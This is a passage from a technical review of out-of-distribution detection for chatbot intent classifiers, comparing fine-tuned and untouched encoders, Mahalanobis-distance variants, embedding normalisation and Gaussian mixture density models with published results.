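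*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared RoBERTa without fine-tuning to versions fine-tuned for ten passes through the ID data. In eight of the paper's tests, the ID and OOD texts came from different corpora. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ID text, a Mahalanobis detector on the encoder without fine-tuning missed 0% of the OOD text in six of these tests, and 1.2% and 0.4% in the other two. In the seven tests with newsgroup posts as ID data, the three standard fine-tuning methods gave miss rates between about 9% and 35%.

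The results reversed on the ninth test, which split news items by topic, with some topics as ID data and others as OOD data. The table compares AUROC for the encoder without fine-tuning and for one fine-tuned with cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers.

| ID and OOD data | Detector | Untouched | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, sentences from an inference dataset | Mahalanobis | 100.0% | 94.5% |
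| Long film reviews, short film reviews | Mahalanobis | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| News topics, unseen news topics | Mahalanobis | 55.0% | 87.7% |
| News topics, unseen news topics | Nearest neighbour | 81.6% | 92.5% |

The nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to a nearby training example, scored 81.6% without fine-tuning. The embeddings therefore already contained some information about the unseen topics, although the Mahalanobis detector could hardly use it. Even after fine-tuning, both detectors missed nearly 47% of requests on unseen topics at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID items.

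The news test is the closest of the nine to an ordinary dialogue system, where supported and unsupported requests come from the same users. CLINC150's out-of-scope queries appear among the tests with 0% misses, but Uppaal and colleagues compared them with newsgroup posts instead of CLINC150's supported requests. This made the test easy, because the two kinds of text came from different corpora.

### How fine-tuning rearranges the embeddings

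Before fine-tuning, the encoder puts most text from one source into a single cluster. Uppaal and colleagues measured this in newsgroup posts on 20 topics, using the angles between vectors. The centres of the topics were only 1.5 degrees apart on average, and a post was typically 4.3 degrees from the centre of its own topic, so the topics overlapped almost completely. After one pass of fine-tuning, the centres were about 91 degrees apart and posts were about 20 degrees from the centre of their own topic.

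The training objective explains why. Suppose the classifier's output layer has a weight vector w_k for each intent k and assigns that intent probability p_k. For a request with embedding h and correct intent y, cross-entropy is −log p_y, and its gradient with respect to the embedding is

∂(−log p_y)/∂h = Σ_k p_k w_k − w_y

Training moves the embedding against this gradient, toward the correct intent's weight vector and away from those of wrong intents that got a high probability. Over thousands of requests, this splits the single cluster into one per intent. If there are only two classes, every push on the embedding is parallel to the line between their weight vectors. Keeping information about style, length or source lowers the loss only if it helps to predict the class.

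Fine-tuning makes requests with unseen intents easier to detect, but it makes text from another source harder to detect. Before fine-tuning, a request with an unseen intent lies inside the one large cluster, where the density is high. Afterwards, it tends to land in the gaps between intent clusters, where there is little ID data. Text from another source starts in its own cluster, far from the ID data. Fine-tuning moves it between the intent clusters it most resembles, which brings it closer to the ID data.

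Losing information matters more here than changing scale. If training only shrank all differences in style to a tenth of their size, a Mahalanobis distance would stay the same, because it divides by the spread in each direction. Detection suffers when the network gives different styles the same values. A nearest-neighbour detector that uses plain Euclidean distance is more vulnerable, because shrinking alone can make a difference in style too small to detect.

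These effects grow with training, so the best time to stop depends on the kind of shift. With long film reviews as ID data and short ones as OOD data, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector fell from 95.1% after one pass to 89.3% after ten. On unseen news topics, it rose from 82.9% to 88.7%. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early as a compromise, but early stopping suits background shifts. On the news data, stopping after one pass would also have given a classification accuracy of 74.5% instead of 89.0%.

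### Tests on dialogue data

The group that proposed averaging over layers found the same trade-off with more datasets, including two from dialogue. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) built four tests with background shifts and four with semantic shifts. They ran Mahalanobis detectors on RoBERTa with and without fine-tuning, then combined the two scores. The table gives the share of OOD text each method missed at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID text.

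| Test | Untouched | Fine-tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background shifts, average | 29.9% | 81.0% | 36.9% |
| Semantic shifts, average | 70.7% | 33.9% | 36.1% |
| CLINC150 | 73.3% | 12.3% | 14.9% |
| ROSTD | 31.3% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

The title's claim that fine-tuning "deteriorates" general detection is accurate for a detector that has to catch both kinds of shift. But if the detector's job is to catch unsupported requests, the same results strongly favour fine-tuning, which reduced the miss rate on CLINC150 by a factor of six.

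To find out what the encoder was losing during fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues trained two small classifiers to recover general properties from its embeddings. One predicted sentence length, and the other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both became less accurate as fine-tuning went on. A model trained on short film reviews also got worse at detecting long ones, even though the long reviews averaged 230 tokens and the short ones 19, so length alone would nearly separate them. These declines are consistent with fine-tuning discarding general features, but they don't prove that losing these particular features caused the detection failures.

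Chen and colleagues favour rejecting text even if only its style has changed, because accuracy tends to drop significantly on such text and errors can have serious consequences. For a bank's assistant, that argument is stronger for a request to transfer money than for a question about opening hours.

### Limiting the damage

Some of the harm may come from the start of training. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that a new output layer begins with random or arbitrary weights. While it is still learning, the layers below change to suit it, distorting features that were already good. They proposed training the output layer alone first, then the whole network. On ten image datasets, this gave 10% better accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data and slightly better accuracy on familiar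 data.

However, their experiments measured classification accuracy, and the remedy worked less well for detecting unfamiliar text. When Chen and colleagues tried it, misses on background shifts fell from 81.0% to 60.3%, but misses on semantic shifts rose from 33.9% to 41.6%. A learning rate ten times higher for the output layer reduced misses on both kinds of shift, but only by two to five percentage points. Another approach adds a training objective that keeps different classes at least a set distance apart. It cut misses on background shifts to 51.7% but raised those on semantic shifts to 37.6%.

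Freezing the encoder and training only the output layer would avoid the distortion, but it makes the classifier less accurate. On newsgroup posts, Uppaal and colleagues got 61% accuracy this way after 100 passes through the training data, against 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning. A team can avoid this trade-off by running two encoders, a fine-tuned one to pick the intent and an unmodified one to detect unfamiliar text.

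### Not all untouched encoders are alike

The case for fine-tuning on dialogue data rests partly on how poorly the encoder performed without it in these comparisons. RoBERTa was trained to fill in missing words, which didn't require the vector of its opening marker to summarise a sentence. Chen and colleagues found that averaging the token vectors from its first and last layers reduced misses on semantic shifts from 70.7% to 47.5% without any training, although misses on background shifts rose from 29.9% to 36.0%. Uppaal and colleagues saw almost no difference between the marker's vector and mean pooling, but they compared them only on tests where both scored close to 100%.

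Other encoders are already trained to produce useful sentence vectors. *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without any In-Domain Labels* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) used a larger RoBERTa trained on pairs of sentences and fitted a density to its mean-pooled vectors without training it further. The detector's AUROC on ROSTD was 99.77%, so it can miss at most 4.6% of OOD requests at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID ones. The basic RoBERTa with its marker's vector missed 31.3%. The pooling and the density model also differed, so the encoder may not account for the whole gap.

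Encoders of this type still differ in how well they detect OOD text. In their 2022 tests on text from other tasks, Chen and colleagues compared two sentence encoders, both built on the base version of RoBERTa. Without further training, one missed 11.5% of OOD text on average and the other missed 28.6%.

Recent work on dialogue still uses pretrained encoders without further training. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* uses a small sentence encoder, MiniLM, this way. It makes the model of the ID data more flexible by giving each intent several cluster centres, since requests with the same intent can differ in wording and emphasis.

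### Training without intent labels

Fine-tuning with cross-entropy requires an intent label for every training request. A company with thousands of logged but unlabeled requests can still adapt an encoder to them. For example, it can continue the encoder's original training by hiding words in these requests and having the network predict the hidden words. Xu and colleagues found that this raised their detector's AUROC on CLINC150 from 78.6% to 80.1%. Training the encoder instead to tell supported requests from sentences in books and Wikipedia raised it to 80.5%, and using both methods gave the 84.4% reported earlier.

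Jin and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of intent labels more directly by having the encoder form clusters of its own. Their training combines two objectives:

L = L_cluster + γ L_contrastive

The clustering part starts with K cluster centres and gives each sentence a degree of membership in every cluster, based on its distance from the centre. It then squares the memberships and rescales them, so that a sentence already close to one centre moves closer still. If the clusters are equally large, memberships of 60%, 30% and 10% become targets of about 78%, 20% and 2%. If the clusters differ in size, an extra adjustment keeps the large ones from absorbing all the sentences.

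For the contrastive part, the encoder processes each sentence twice with different units switched off at random, which gives two slightly different vectors. Training pulls these two together and pushes them away from the vectors of other sentences. After training, the researchers fit a Gaussian mixture to the mean-pooled vectors from the last layer. One component worked best, so the density model was a single Gaussian.

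The table compares AUROC for untrained encoders, this method and a Mahalanobis detector whose encoder was fine-tuned with labels. Stackoverflow contains titles of programming questions, and Searchsnippets contains text from web search results.

| Dataset | Untrained | Label-free training | Training with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 99.77% | 99.73% | 99.80% |
| SNIPS | 94.09% | 97.56% | 98.30% |
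| Stackoverflow | 73.07% | 83.65% | 92.00% |
| Searchsnippets | 82.93% | 94.70% | 97.26% |

The first and last columns show results for the better of two encoders, one of which is about five times as large as the encoder used for label-free training. Label-free training recovered most of the benefit of labels on SNIPS and Searchsnippets. It recovered a little over half on Stackoverflow, perhaps because 13 or 14 related programming topics are harder to discover than a few distinct intents. There was no room for improvement on ROSTD.

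Training the encoder on only one of the two objectives can make the detector worse than leaving the encoder untrained. On SNIPS, contrastive training alone reduced AUROC to 84.5%, well below the untrained encoder's score. On Stackoverflow, clustering alone reduced it to 50.8%, about the same as guessing.

The method needs no intent labels, but Jin and colleagues used validation data to tune its settings, including the number of clusters K, the number of Gaussian components and the weight γ, which ranged from 0.1 to 4.0 across the four datasets. Counting the real classes would not always have given the best K, which was 30 for Searchsnippets although the ID data had six topics. On SNIPS, the validation data included sentences from withheld intents marked as OOD. Without OOD examples for tuning, the gains might well be smaller.

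### Combining two representations

An untouched encoder and a fine-tuned one fail on different inputs, so a detector can use both. Chen and colleagues compute a Mahalanobis distance from each encoder, standardize each distance using its mean and standard deviation on ID validation data, and average the results. Standardizing puts the distances on the same scale, and the method needs no OOD examples. If a request's distance is two standard deviations above the mean for the untouched encoder and exactly at the mean for the fine-tuned one, the combined score is 1.

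Across all eight tests, the combined detector missed 36.5% of OOD text, against 50.3% for the untouched encoder and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one. Averaging five fine-tuned models lowered the miss rate only to 55.4%, so the benefit came from combining different representations, not just from using more models. The combined detector requires a second encoder pass for every request. For an assistant that mostly receives ordinary typed requests, the fine-tuned encoder alone was slightly better, missing 12.3% on CLINC150 against 14.9% for the combination. The combination helps protect against other kinds of input, such as pasted documents.

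Rashwan and colleagues combine representations earlier in the process. Their system, DROID, pairs a general encoder with a domain-adapted one. The adapted encoder learns from unlabelled text to give a sentence with missing words nearly the same vector as the complete sentence. Neither encoder changes after that. Small networks reduce each encoder's output to 256 numbers, and a classifier uses all 512 to choose among the known intents and an extra class for unknown ones.

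The text used to adapt the encoder had a large effect. In one test, Rashwan and colleagues used banking requests with only a quarter of the intents known. An encoder adapted to CLINC150's requests, which also include banking, reached an F1 of 89.2% on known intents and 94.2% on unknown ones. A general-purpose version of the same encoder reached 67.0% and 86.6%. Adapting it to unrelated text, questions from a forum for Ubuntu users, did no better, at 63.4% and 86.6%.

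DROID, however, is a supervised classifier, not a density model. It was trained on general-knowledge questions labelled as unknown and on artificial examples made by mixing the representations of two requests with different intents. Rashwan and colleagues say they tuned its threshold only on ID data, but the validation set they used also contains 221 general-knowledge questions. In their comparison, the layer-by-layer Mahalanobis method had an average F1 of only 66.2% on CLINC150's unknown intents, far below DROID's, but it had no examples of what to reject. Their table also lists identical softmax results for CLINC150 and Stackoverflow, which is almost certainly a copying error.

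## Fitting one Gaussian and measuring distance from it

Most of the density detectors compared so far score a request by its Mahalanobis distance from the supported requests. This distance comes from one of the simplest density models, the multivariate Gaussian, which extends the bell curve to many dimensions. Fitting the Gaussian requires computing only averages, and ranking requests by its density is equivalent to ranking them by this distance.

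### From density to distance

A Gaussian has two parameters. The mean μ is the average of the N training embeddings v_1, …, v_N. The covariance matrix C records how much each of the D numbers in an embedding varies and how each pair of them varies together:

C = (1/N) Σ_n (v_n − μ)(v_n − μ)ᵀ

The density at a new embedding v is

p(v) = (2π)^(−D/2) |C|^(−1/2) exp(−d²/2)

Here |C| is the determinant of C, which grows with the volume the data occupy, and d is the Mahalanobis distance:

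d² = (v − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − μ)

Taking the logarithm gives

log p(v) = −d²/2 − (D/2) log 2π − (1/2) log |C|

Only the first term depends on the request. The other two are the same for every request, so they can't change the ranking. The rule "flag x if log p < τ" becomes

flag x if d² > −2τ − D log 2π − log |C|

A detector that uses the distance therefore flags the same requests as one that uses the density, and both have the same AUROC. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, used this identity to measure how surprising each word is at each layer of a language model. Li chose a Gaussian because, among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, it has the highest entropy and so adds the fewest assumptions.

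The equivalence between distance and density holds only while C is fixed. Suppose two intents have the same covariance except that one spreads ten times as widely along a single dimension. If a request is two standard deviations from both means, its density under the wider Gaussian is a tenth of its density under the narrower one.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Imagine embeddings of only two numbers, with mean zero, variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, and the squared distance is

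d² = x²/4 + y²/0.25

The point (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25. The point (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 2.25/0.25 = 9, although its Euclidean distance from the mean is only half as large.

For two-dimensional Gaussian data, 95% of points have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 5.99. A detector with that limit accepts (3, 0) and flags (0, 1.5), although the second point is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance. About 32% of supported requests would have a larger Mahalanobis distance than the first point, and 1.1% would have a larger one than the second. The boundary is an ellipse that extends 4.9 units from the mean along its long axis and 1.2 along its short axis.

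Correlation tilts the ellipse. If both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they usually rise and fall together, so the point (1, 1) has a squared distance of about 1.05, while the squared distance of (1, −1) is 20. Each number in (1, −1) is only one standard deviation from its mean, so a detector that checked the numbers separately would miss that their combination is unusual.

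### What changes in 768 dimensions

If the 768-number embeddings of BERT or RoBERTa were Gaussian, the squared distance would be the sum of 768 independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2. It would average 768 with a standard deviation of √1,536, or about 39, and 95% of supported requests would fall below about 834.

This makes an oddity in a single direction hard to detect. An otherwise average request has to be about eight standard deviations off in one direction before its squared distance rises from 768 to 834. Small deviations across many directions are easier to detect. If a request deviates by 5% more than usual in every direction, its squared distance is about 847 and the detector flags it.

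Real embeddings are not exactly Gaussian. The difference appears in the spread of their squared distances, and especially in the tail, but not in the average. When developers compute C from the training embeddings, the average squared distance of those same embeddings is exactly 768, whatever the shape of the data.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, examined this in image classifiers. In SwinV2, the lengths of the vectors varied far more than a Gaussian allows, both within classes and between them, and plots of individual directions showed too many extreme values. Differences in length matter because the distance squares them. A vector that lies 10% further from the mean in the same direction has a squared distance 21% larger. From a squared distance of 768, that is an increase of about four standard deviations. However, another model, a vision transformer with a different training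 recipe, came close to the Gaussian pattern.

Language embeddings aren't always Gaussian either, as Li acknowledges, but it is unclear which other distribution would fit better. A developer therefore shouldn't use 834, the value from a statistical table, as the threshold. Scoring held-out supported requests gives a threshold that reflects the actual tail of their scores.

### One mean per intent, or one mean for everything

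Fine-tuning gives each intent a cluster of its own, and a single mean describes 150 clusters poorly. The class-conditional form has a mean μ_k for each intent k and uses the distance to the nearest one:

d²(v) = min_k (v − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − μ_k)

All intents share the matrix C, which now measures the spread of requests around the mean of their own intent. A separate matrix for each intent would follow the clusters more closely, but a covariance matrix for 768 numbers has 295,296 distinct entries, and CLINC150 has only 100 training sentences per intent. Even the shared matrix is hard to estimate from very few examples, as Talur, Smirnov and Missault showed in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2023).

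The shared matrix also explains how the distance relates to softmax confidence. Multiplying out the square gives

−½(v − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − μ_k) = μ_kᵀC⁻¹v − ½μ_kᵀC⁻¹μ_k − ½vᵀC⁻¹v

The first two terms on the right, plus the log of the intent's frequency, have the same form as a classifier's logit for intent k. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, trace the method's original motivation to this resemblance. The last term is the same for every intent, so it cancels in softmax, which depends only on differences between logits, but it remains in the Mahalanobis distance.

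The marginal form, by contrast, does not separate requests by intent. It has one mean for all supported requests and one covariance matrix for their total spread, as in the formulas at the start. Fitting it requires no intent labels, although the encoder may already have been trained on them.

A single Gaussian fitted to all intents can miss the gaps between them. Suppose, in one dimension, that two equally common intents have means at −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1. The total variance is 10. For a request at 0, midway between the intents, the class-conditional squared distance is 9 and the marginal squared distance is 0. For a request at 3, the centre of one intent, the class-conditional squared distance is 0 and the marginal one is 0.9. The marginal model therefore assigns a higher density to the midpoint than to the centre of either intent.

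Image researchers had refined the class-conditional distance in two ways: changing the input slightly before scoring it, and summing the distances from several layers. In *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2021) found that neither refinement transferred directly to spoken requests. Adding a little noise makes sense for pixels but not for words, and simply summing the distances across layers made detection much worse. They instead passed the earlier layers' features through tanh, which squeezes numbers into the range −1 to 1, before computing and summing the distances.

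### Which directions carry the signal

Given the flaw in the marginal form, it is surprising how well it works. The reason becomes clearer after a change of axes. Principal component analysis rotates the axes so that the first points in the direction where the data vary most, the second in the direction of most remaining variation, and so on, with no correlation between them. If λ_i is the variance along component i and y_i is the request's deviation from the mean along it, then

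d² = Σ_i y_i² / λ_i

In the correlated example above, the components run along the two diagonals, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The point (1, −1) is unusual because it deviates only along the second component, where the variance is small. The squared distance gives the most weight to directions in which familiar data vary least. For example, a deviation of 1 adds 100 to the squared distance along a component with a variance of 0.01, but only 0.01 along one with a variance of 100.

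Kamoi and Kobayashi used this version to find out which directions matter. They took a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested whether the distance could identify photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. The classifier's features had 512 components, of which the first nine accounted for about 70% of the variance. They then computed a partial distance by adding up the terms for only some of the components.

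| Components | Accuracy at naming the object | AUROC for detecting house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.92% |
| First 9 | 94.1% | 88.09% |
| 10th to 512th | 20.5% | 94.05% |

The first nine components contained everything the classifier needed, but the remaining 503 were better for detecting house numbers. Those 503 were nearly useless for classifying objects, with accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. The accuracy and AUROC columns come from slightly different components, because the researchers subtracted the class means only for detection. The marginal version avoids this difference and supports the same conclusion, with an AUROC of 93.92% from all the components and 93.94% without the first nine.

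A likely explanation is that training keeps familiar images within a narrow range along the low-variance components but doesn't limit unfamiliar ones in this way. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that unfamiliar images varied more than familiar ones along these components. This also explains why ignoring class labels did so little harm. The labels mostly determine positions along the first few components, while most of the evidence that an image was unfamiliar came from the other components.

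Because the distance and softmax confidence seemed to depend on different information, Kamoi and Kobayashi combined them. Results were mixed when the test images came from a different collection than the unfamiliar images used for tuning. Adding a softmax score to the marginal distance raised AUROC from 92.9% to 98.8% in one test but lowered it from 85.1% to 70.0% in another.

### The 2021 benchmark on dialogue data

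Podolskiy and colleagues brought these distances to dialogue in 2021, in a comparison covering old and new encoders. The simplest was a bag of words, which represents a sentence by its word counts. Two older kinds of neural network, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time, both started from pretrained word vectors. The most recent encoders were BERT and RoBERTa, each in a base, a large and a distilled version. A distilled version is a smaller network trained to imitate a larger one.

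They trained every encoder on the intent labels, then used it both as a classifier with a softmax score and as a source of embeddings for the Mahalanobis distance. They also included the likelihood ratio, which Gangal and colleagues had found to work best on dialogue. It compares a sentence's probability under a language model trained on the supported requests with its probability under a background model trained on noisy copies of them. The table gives average AUROC over ten runs, with RoBERTa in its standard version.

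| Detector | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, softmax | 91.5% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| LSTM, softmax | 90.9% | 73.7% | 81.7% |
| CNN, softmax | 94.1% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| CNN, Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 98.1% | 87.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 91.4% | 97.7% | 83.5% |
| RoBERTa, softmax | 97.1% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance had the highest score on all three datasets. On CLINC150, replacing softmax with the distance added 1.3 points for RoBERTa, which is more than the standard deviations between runs (0.1 and 0.6 points). Changing the encoder made a larger difference, as replacing the CNN with RoBERTa added 3.2 points to the distance-based detector.

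The distance can also do worse than softmax. On SNIPS, it lowered the CNN's AUROC from 93.7% to 87.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points across runs. The CNN had learned to separate the intents well enough to classify requests, but that didn't guarantee that distance in its embedding space would reliably indicate unfamiliar requests.

BERT with the Mahalanobis distance reached 97.3% on CLINC150, about one point below RoBERTa. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the gap to RoBERTa's larger and more varied training data, although they didn't test that explanation separately. Larger versions of the encoders improved detection more on CLINC150 than on ROSTD. Distillation hurt detection with softmax but not with the Mahalanobis distance, which is useful for an assistant that has to run on a phone.

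### Why fine-tuned embeddings suit the distance

To explain these results, Podolskiy and colleagues measured how fine-tuned RoBERTa arranged the 150 intents of CLINC150. The average cosine similarity between two intent means was 0, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the means were nearly at right angles. The CNN's average was 0.35. RoBERTa's means were also about equally far from the origin, with an average length of 19.75 and a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 23.07 and 1.38 for the CNN. Requests stayed close to their own intent's mean, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

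With 150 tight clusters in 768 dimensions, nearly all the variation among supported requests fits into about 150 directions, and they hardly vary in the more than 600 others. When Podolskiy and colleagues broke the marginal distance into its components, unsupported requests varied more along the components after the 150th than along the earlier ones. This pattern didn't appear in supported requests, in RoBERTa before fine-tuning, or in the CNN. The result matches what Kamoi and Kobayashi had found in images, and it is another reason to fine-tune a model meant to catch unsupported requests.

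It also explains why Euclidean distance did far worse than every form of the Mahalanobis distance in their comparison. Suppose supported requests have a variance of 1 along 150 directions and 0.01 along the other 618, and that an unfamiliar request typically deviates twice as much as a supported one along those 618. The table shows the average squared distances.

| Squared distance | Supported requests | Unfamiliar request | Difference in standard deviations |
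|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 156 | 175 | 1.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 768 | 2,622 | 47 |

Real data are much less tidy than this, but the mechanism is the same. Ordinary variation in 150 directions makes the shift hard to detect with Euclidean distance, and dividing by the variance makes it detectable.

Podolskiy and colleagues found little difference between the class-conditional, marginal and partial distances on the full training data. With less data, the marginal and partial distances were more stable.

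### Subtracting a background distance

Low-variance directions don't help detect every kind of unfamiliar input. Photographs of house numbers look nothing like photographs of animals and vehicles. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) studied harder cases, such as telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different kinds of object. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the unfamiliar images stood out only along the 120 components with the most variance. Both groups had about the same distances along the remaining components, and including these in the total obscured the difference.

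Ren and colleagues reproduced the failure with artificial data. Each point had 1,024 numbers, but only the first was informative. For that number, the two familiar classes had means of −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the unfamiliar points were centred on −3 and 3. An unfamiliar point was therefore about eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. The other 1,023 numbers had the same distribution for all points, but their total contribution to the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 45. The plain distance reached an AUROC of only 83.1%, although the first number alone completely separated familiar from unfamiliar points.

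Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the marginal squared distance d_0² from the class-conditional one:

r(v) = min_k [d_k²(v) − d_0²(v)]

Up to a constant, this is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the density of all the familiar data and the density of the nearest class. The 1,023 uninformative numbers have the same mean and variance in both models, so their contributions cancel. AUROC rose to 100% on the artificial data and from 75.0% to 81.1% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. A partial distance with the best choice of components reached 79.7% on the same CIFAR comparison.

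Ren and colleagues also tested CLINC150, using BERT:

| Encoder | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 75.48% | 91.98% | – |
| Fine-tuned | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |

The subtraction added more than 16 points without fine-tuning and nothing after it. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help to tell intents apart, so there is little background left to subtract. For a dialogue system with a fine-tuned encoder, the plain distance is as good a choice as the relative one. The relative distance is more useful to a team that can't fine-tune but has intent labels, since the method needs them to compute a mean for each intent.

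The cancellation also hides requests that are unusual only in a direction unrelated to intent, such as style, because both distances rise by about the same amount. A detector that also has to catch pasted documents or letters might therefore do better with the plain distance.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, likewise found, in a wider range of image models, that the relative distance usually beat the plain one. The gains were largest for models that hadn't been fine-tuned on the familiar images. They also found that the directions that matter vary by model. Some models reached nearly their best performance with only a few high-variance components, while one did best with mainly the low-variance ones. The results on house numbers and on CIFAR-100 can therefore both be right, for different embeddings and different kinds of unfamiliar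 input.

### Scaling embeddings to the same length

Newer work tries to make the embeddings fit the Gaussian better. Müller and Hein divide every vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance:

v̂ = v / ‖v‖

Scaling each vector to length 1 leaves only its direction, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). Before scaling, short vectors in SwinV2 got small distances whether or not the image was familiar, so the detector accepted unfamiliar images that produced short vectors. Plain black images are one example, because they cause little activity in the network. SwinV2 failed 10 of 17 tests with such simple artificial images before the change and none after it.

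Across 44 image models, scaling reduced the average share of unfamiliar images that the plain distance missed from 42.5% to 34.9%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The relative distance improved less, from 41.8% to 38.9%. The plain distance improved in 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions came from the training recipe that already produced well-behaved lengths, which supports Müller and Hein's explanation of why scaling works.

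Janiak and colleagues divided each vector v by ‖v‖^β, where β sets the amount of scaling. A β of 0 leaves the vector unchanged, 1 gives it unit length, and values in between shrink the differences in length without removing them. The best β varied widely between models and test sets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates the differences. They therefore chose β for each model from the geometry of the familiar data, without using any unfamiliar images. Over 12 models, average FPR@95 was 37.2% without scaling, 36.0% with unit length and 35.3% with the chosen β, a small gain over unit length for a fairly elaborate procedure.

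*MahaVar* (2026) builds on unit-length scaling by using the distances to all the classes, not only the nearest. A familiar input tends to be much closer to one class mean than to the others, so its distances vary more than those of an unfamiliar input. The method adds a term to the score for this variance. In a dialogue system, a request to freeze a card should be close to one intent and far from the other 149, whereas a request for a poem might be moderately far from all of them.

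Müller and Hein, and Janiak and colleagues, tested scaling only on images, so it is uncertain how much a dialogue system would gain from it. The intent means in fine-tuned RoBERTa already have nearly equal lengths, which suggests less room for improvement there, although the lengths for individual requests could still vary. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* nonetheless uses scaling in a dialogue detector. It combines normalised sentence embeddings with a simpler, diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which uses the variance of each number but ignores correlations. It divides the distance to each cluster centre by a radius learned for that cluster, and accepts a request if the smallest result is at most 1. A diagonal distance needs far fewer estimates than a full covariance matrix, but it can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. In the correlated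 example, it would give (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same squared distance of 2.

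## Mixtures, kernels, neighbours and one-class boundaries

A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it can assign high density to the gaps between clusters of supported requests. Using one mean per intent avoids this, but it requires intent labels and, with a shared covariance matrix, assumes that every cluster has the same shape.

Ten supported requests, each embedded as a single number, are enough to compare the alternatives. Five requests to freeze a card lie close together at −4.2, −4.1, −4, −3.9 and −3.8, because people word them similarly. Five requests to transfer money are more spread out, at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The ten values have mean 0 and variance about 17. A new request at 0 is at least 2 units from every supported request, yet a single Gaussian gives it a density of 0.097, compared with 0.060 at the centre of either cluster. Any threshold that rejects the new request also rejects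 all ten supported ones.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture adds up several Gaussians, called components, each with its own mean, covariance matrix and weight:

p(v) = Σ_k π_k N(v; μ_k, C_k)

The weights π_k add up to one, so the mixture is a true density. With one component for each cluster in the example, the density at 0 is 0.0026. The lowest density at any supported request is 0.052, twenty times as high, so a threshold of 0.01 accepts all ten requests and rejects requests that fall in the empty middle.

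If developers have intent labels, they can compute each component directly from its own requests. Without labels, they need the components to assign the requests and the assignments to compute the components. Expectation-maximisation solves this by starting from a guess and alternating between two steps:

1. For each request, compute the probability that it came from each component.
2. Recompute each component's weight, mean and covariance from all the requests, weighting each request by that probability.

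Suppose the starting means are −1 and 1, with equal weights and variances of 1. The request at 2 has a 98% probability of belonging to the right-hand component, and one round moves the means to −3.97 and 4.00. A round never makes the training data less likely under the model, but the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, so developers usually try several starting points.

A component with too few requests causes a worse problem. If it sits exactly on the request at 6 and its variance shrinks toward zero, the density there grows without limit. An older version of *Gaussian mixture models*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, warns about these infinite likelihoods. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the variances. The current guide covers how to choose the number of components.

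To choose the number of components, developers can minimise the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = m ln N − 2 ln L

Here m is the number of parameters, N the number of requests and L the likelihood of the training data. According to scikit-learn, the criterion finds the true number of components only with plenty of data that came from a Gaussian mixture. Its choice also depends heavily on the kind of covariance matrix. With 768 numbers per embedding, another component with a full matrix adds 296,065 parameters. For 15,000 requests, it lowers the BIC only if it raises the average log-likelihood per request by at least 95. A component with a diagonal matrix adds 1,537 parameters and has to raise the average by only 0.5. Comparing likelihoods on held-out supported requests is a more direct test.

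Adding components to a mixture doesn't always help, and Jin and colleagues got their best results with a single component. Another option is to change the embeddings to suit the mixture. Lang and colleagues describe a 2020 method that uses the meaning of the intent labels to train the encoder to form dense, ball-shaped clusters.

### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation doesn't require choosing a number of clusters. It places a small Gaussian on every training request and averages them:

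p(v) = (1/N) Σ_n (2πh²)^(−D/2) exp(−‖v − v_n‖² / 2h²)

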